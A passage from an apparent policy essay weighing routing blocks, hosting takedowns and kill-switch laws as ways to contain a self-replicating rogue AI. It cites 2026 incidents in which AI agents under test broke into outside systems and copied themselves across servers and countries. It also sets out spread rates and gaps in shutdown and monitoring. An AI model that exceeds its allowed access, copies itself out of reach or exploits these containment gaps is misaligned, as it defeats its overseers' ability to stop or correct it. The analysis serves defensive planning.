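If a ROA were loose enough, a government could evade the checks by naming the true holder as the origin, as the attacker did in the Hetzner hijack. But other networks couldn't tell this apart from a crime, and they are starting to adopt path checks that would expose it.

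The dilemma is less severe if networks act by agreement. Each could install null routes for the 40 addresses on its own routers, much as some already discard traffic to prefixes on Spamhaus's DROP list. No false route would cross a border for ROV to reject, and the other servers in each /24 would stay online. Many networks would act late or not at all, as with Bitcanal, but one mistaken decision could not cut a server off everywhere.

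### Why ask the hosting company first?

A hosting company can switch off the server, which routing cannot do. This stops the copy of the AI on that machine for everyone, without affecting other customers' servers. The company can also preserve the server's disk for investigators and check whether the same customer has rented other machines.

A server behind a null route keeps running, so the AI on it could continue any work that needed no outside connection, and it would be back online as soon as the null route ended. Vermeer's point that an Internet shutdown would contain a rogue AI without eradicating it also applies to blocking a single address.

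Getting every hosting company to act is the difficult part. Forty companies could be spread across a dozen countries, and some might ignore requests, as the criminal hosts' operators did. In Palisade's test, the agent crossed national borders as easily as it moved between machines in the same region. The researchers said this would be a "jurisdictional nightmare" for anyone trying to shut it down, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now hack computers and copy themselves*.

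A company whose server had been hacked would probably be more willing to help, but it might not know about the hack. When Anthropic investigated its three incidents, it reached two of the affected organisations, and neither had noticed the activity.

Laws aimed at AI developers would not solve this problem. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* describes the AI Kill Switch Act, a bill that two members of the US Congress introduced on 23 July 2026. It would require large developers to be able to slow, suspend or shut down their most powerful models if the Secretary of Homeland Security ordered it. These controls would help while a model was running on its developer's computers, but the developer could not use them on a copy running on someone else's server.

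Even AI systems that stay with their developers can be hard to turn off. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) reports that powerful systems run across many computers, so they have no single off switch.

### An AI that moves faster than orders do

Palisade's agent took about 54 minutes for each of its three stages. At that pace, the agent could have reached two more computers in the 2 hours and 12 minutes PCCW took to withdraw Pakistan Telecom's false route. Bitcanal's providers and exchanges took 15 days to cut it off.

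A list of 40 addresses could quickly become outdated. If every copy of the AI produced another copy every 54 minutes, it would spread from one server to 64 in less than five and a half hours. If only a third of the attempts succeeded, as in Palisade's tests of Qwen3.6-27B, the total would pass 40 in just under 12 hours. Real growth would probably be slower, because the AI would have to find vulnerable computers with enough processing power, and some owners would remove it.

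If the AI moved to another address, the block could also remain and affect the next customer to use the old one, as happens with outdated Spamhaus listings.

The case for routing is also strongest here. Pakistan Telecom's false route spread to its full extent in 105 seconds, and a provider can install a null route on its own routers about as quickly. The provider doesn't need the hosting company's permission or access to the server. It can act at night or when the company refuses to answer, and it can easily reverse the block if the address is wrong. A null route that held for a few hours could stop a server from sending copies of the AI elsewhere while investigators looked for someone able to switch the server off.

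Disconnecting McColo in 2008 disrupted six botnets, which showed that cutting off a few well-chosen servers can disable a much larger system, at least for a while. But the infected computers in a botnet depend on outside instructions, while each copy of the AI in Palisade's test had its own model and instructions and could carry on alone. Routing would work better against a rogue AI that ran on one central cluster and controlled many simpler programs.

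Speed helps only after someone has noticed the AI and found its addresses. In the 2026 incidents, those steps took much longer than stopping the activity.

| Tester | When the activity began | When the tester noticed | How it responded |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | By 11 July, for the break-in at Hugging Face | 19 July | Began stopping the tests the same day |
| Anthropic | April, for the earliest incidents | 23 to 24 July | Stopped all its cybersecurity tests on 23 July |
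| AISI | 25 July | 28 July | Ended all the runs within about an hour |

Faster routing would have saved little time in any of these cases, but better monitoring could have saved days or months. OpenAI now expects its staff to pause an activity that sets off the most severe alerts unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. It wants to eventually have systems that shut down severe cases automatically.

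Providers could automate null routes in the same way, so that an alert from a trusted source took effect without a new order. A false alarm could then cut off an innocent customer before anyone had checked it. That risk is easier to justify when blocking one address for an hour than when blocking a /24 indefinitely.

### Who would decide to act?

RAND ran an exercise four times in 2025 to see how American officials might respond to rogue AI agents. Participants played senior members of the National Security Council (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, *Infinite Potential*, 2025). They first faced a cyberattack of unknown origin that had killed 26 people in Los Angeles. A week later in the scenario, they learned that uncontrolled AI agents had caused the attack and were spreading through computer systems worldwide.

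The participants' choices depended heavily on who they thought was responsible. They considered an attack by China an act of war that called for an assertive response. If a rogue AI was responsible, they wanted to work quickly with China to lock down networks and stop the AI from spreading. They did not think the United States could do both.

They also wanted to know which systems they could shut down separately and what losses the shutdowns would cause, but they had no ready answers. The government would depend on the owners of the affected networks for much of its information. Some steps seemed worthwhile whoever was responsible, such as isolating data centres that might be compromised. A null route inside one country fits that description much better than a false route announced to the world.

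The exercise is evidence of what people in government think they would need, not of which measures would work. Of its 50 participants, 33 were analysts from RAND and elsewhere, and 17 were current or former US officials. Many participants doubted that any response could succeed once the AI had spread as far as it had in the scenario.

No one has settled when an emergency response should begin, either. RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* notes that AI companies' published safety frameworks set no clear thresholds for starting one. Without a threshold, an operator would have to decide during the incident whether the evidence justified cutting off a server.

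A mistake about who was responsible could make a worldwide cut dangerous as well as ineffective. If an American carrier announced false routes to Chinese addresses, China could reasonably take them for an attack, just when the United States might need China's help to switch off the servers.
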